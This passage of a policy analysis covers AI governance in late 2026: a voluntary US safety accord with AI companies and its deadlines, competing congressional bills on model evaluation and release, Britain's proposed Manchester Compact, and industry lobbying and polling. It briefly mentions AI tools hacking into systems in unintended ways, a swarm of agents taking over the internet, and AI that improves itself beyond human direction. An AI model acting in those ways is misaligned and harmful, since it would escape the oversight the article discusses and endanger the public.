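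*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

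None of this limits how fast anyone trains models. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta could therefore sign the accord in September and reject a coordinated slowdown in October without contradicting itself. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's vague reference to future laws or regulations leaves room for something stricter.

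The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. This group had its own difficulties, since it had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", as Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, put it. They agreed on these deadlines:

- **By December 31:** each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hires an outside auditor to do the same. The companies also publish a plan for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网.
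- **In January 2027:** the companies set minimum standards for their internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that reviews by their boards are also due that month.

All of these commitments are voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A bad audit report might still lead a board to delay a model, and a large customer might ask to see the report before buying. But an auditor can't order a delay, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one.

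The accord changed little for Anthropic, which had already promised permanent access to outside evaluators. It called for bigger changes from companies that had promised less, but it didn't address the speed of AI development. Anyone who followed the news before going to Amsterdam had good reason to think that the US government wouldn't slow AI. That supports a forecast that AI development will continue, but the government still has the power to slow it, even if it has decided not to.

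### What could Congress do?

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. None of the duties Amodei describes in his June essay requires a lab to wait.

By early December, members of Congress had made three larger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up evaluations of frontier models and a regulator in the Commerce Department.

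| Proposal | Could the government block a model? | Could it limit how fast capabilities grow? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Yes, if the model is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | No such power reported |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Yes, and a lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model | No such power reported |
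| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, the government could require limits |

An understaffed regulator would let most releases through if it had to act to block them, but would delay releases if labs needed its approval first. The MONITOR Act could therefore slow releases even if the regulator never rejected a model, though a lab could go on training its next model while it waited.

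Only the SAFE AI Act seems to offer what Amodei asked for in September. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in the 6 to 12 months after September 2026. If he is right, the limits would come too late to prevent this.

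In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

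Trump may not want to sign a law on testing and blocking models. His administration already restricts models by private letter and informal request, and a statute could make it publish its reasons and defend them in court. He might change his mind if judges ruled that export-control law doesn't authorize these restrictions, because he would then need Congress to give him the power. Such a law therefore looks possible in the next two years. A limit on the growth of capabilities looks much less likely while Trump believes that "whoever wins AI, wins".

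### The Manchester Compact

In a November 30 statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham shares the concern about self-improving AI that led Amodei to call for pacing, but Burnham's proposal doesn't limit how fast AI is developed.

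The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring them into the same agreement. Rules on reporting incidents would build on the channel they agreed to set up in September. But a group that large usually agrees only on language every member can accept, and members could easily promise to keep humans in control if nobody defines what control means.

Britain also has some power because Google DeepMind is based in London. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Burnham, however, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it means Britain, too, is waiting for other countries before it imposes binding rules.

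### What Amodei asked for in June

Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from the industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei asked the US government to take the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified them.

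He proposed that models trained with more than a set amount of computing power should have to pass tests run by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private firms to do so. The government could act only on those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

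In the June 12 order, the government used the power Amodei had asked for, but without the safeguards he wanted. Anthropic objected, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Although Anthropic had an interest in opposing an order against itself, its objection matches what Amodei had written the week before.

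His June plan would let the government stop a lab from releasing a model that is too good at AI research, but he doesn't say in the essay that the lab would have to stop using the model to build the next one. In September he asked for limits on the rate of progress, and the legal speed limit he proposed in November would partly fill this gap. In June he thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence.

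He also gave a good reason to be cautious about writing rules early. Anthropic had found that requirements in its own safety policy that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its policy in a few weeks, but Congress may need years to correct a law.

### Money and lobbying

Other companies have asked for regulation and then worked against it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The next month Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, arguing that the law shouldn't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, and said such rules should come from the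 federal government. Google and Meta opposed it too, and the governor vetoed it.

A company can support regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. Amodei admits to mixed feelings about SB 1047, and Anthropic later backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be easier to believe if its leaders had pushed hard for them. Instead, its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. He and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned committee, according to The Straits Times.

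The donations don't prove that anyone bought a policy, and Trump already favoured light regulation. Brockman and Altman wrote in November 2026 that people must remain in control of AI, but lawmakers who remember the earlier campaigns have reason to wait and see which bills OpenAI supports.

Governments also worry about the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. These gains are modest, but the stock market is more exposed to a slowdown. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, and Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

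A limit on training more capable models would lower the profits that investors expect from the next generation, though companies would still need existing data centres to serve customers. Politicians would immediately get the blame for any fall in share prices, but nobody could point to the disaster that a slowdown had prevented.

### What voters want

American public opinion favours slower AI development. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. An October survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research also found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

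These polls show that a politician could support a slowdown without defying the public, but not that voters would accept higher costs or lower share prices to get one, or that they care more about it than about other issues. Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes in the midterms outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favoured safety rules did well.

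Local politics may slow AI sooner than Congress does. Communities across the US have opposed new data centres because of electricity demand and utility bills, and Trump's support for building them was awkward for Republican candidates. If enough towns refuse permission, labs will have less computing power for training. That would slow AI development without a treaty or federal law, but the delay would depend on where people object, and nothing would require labs to use the extra time for safety work.
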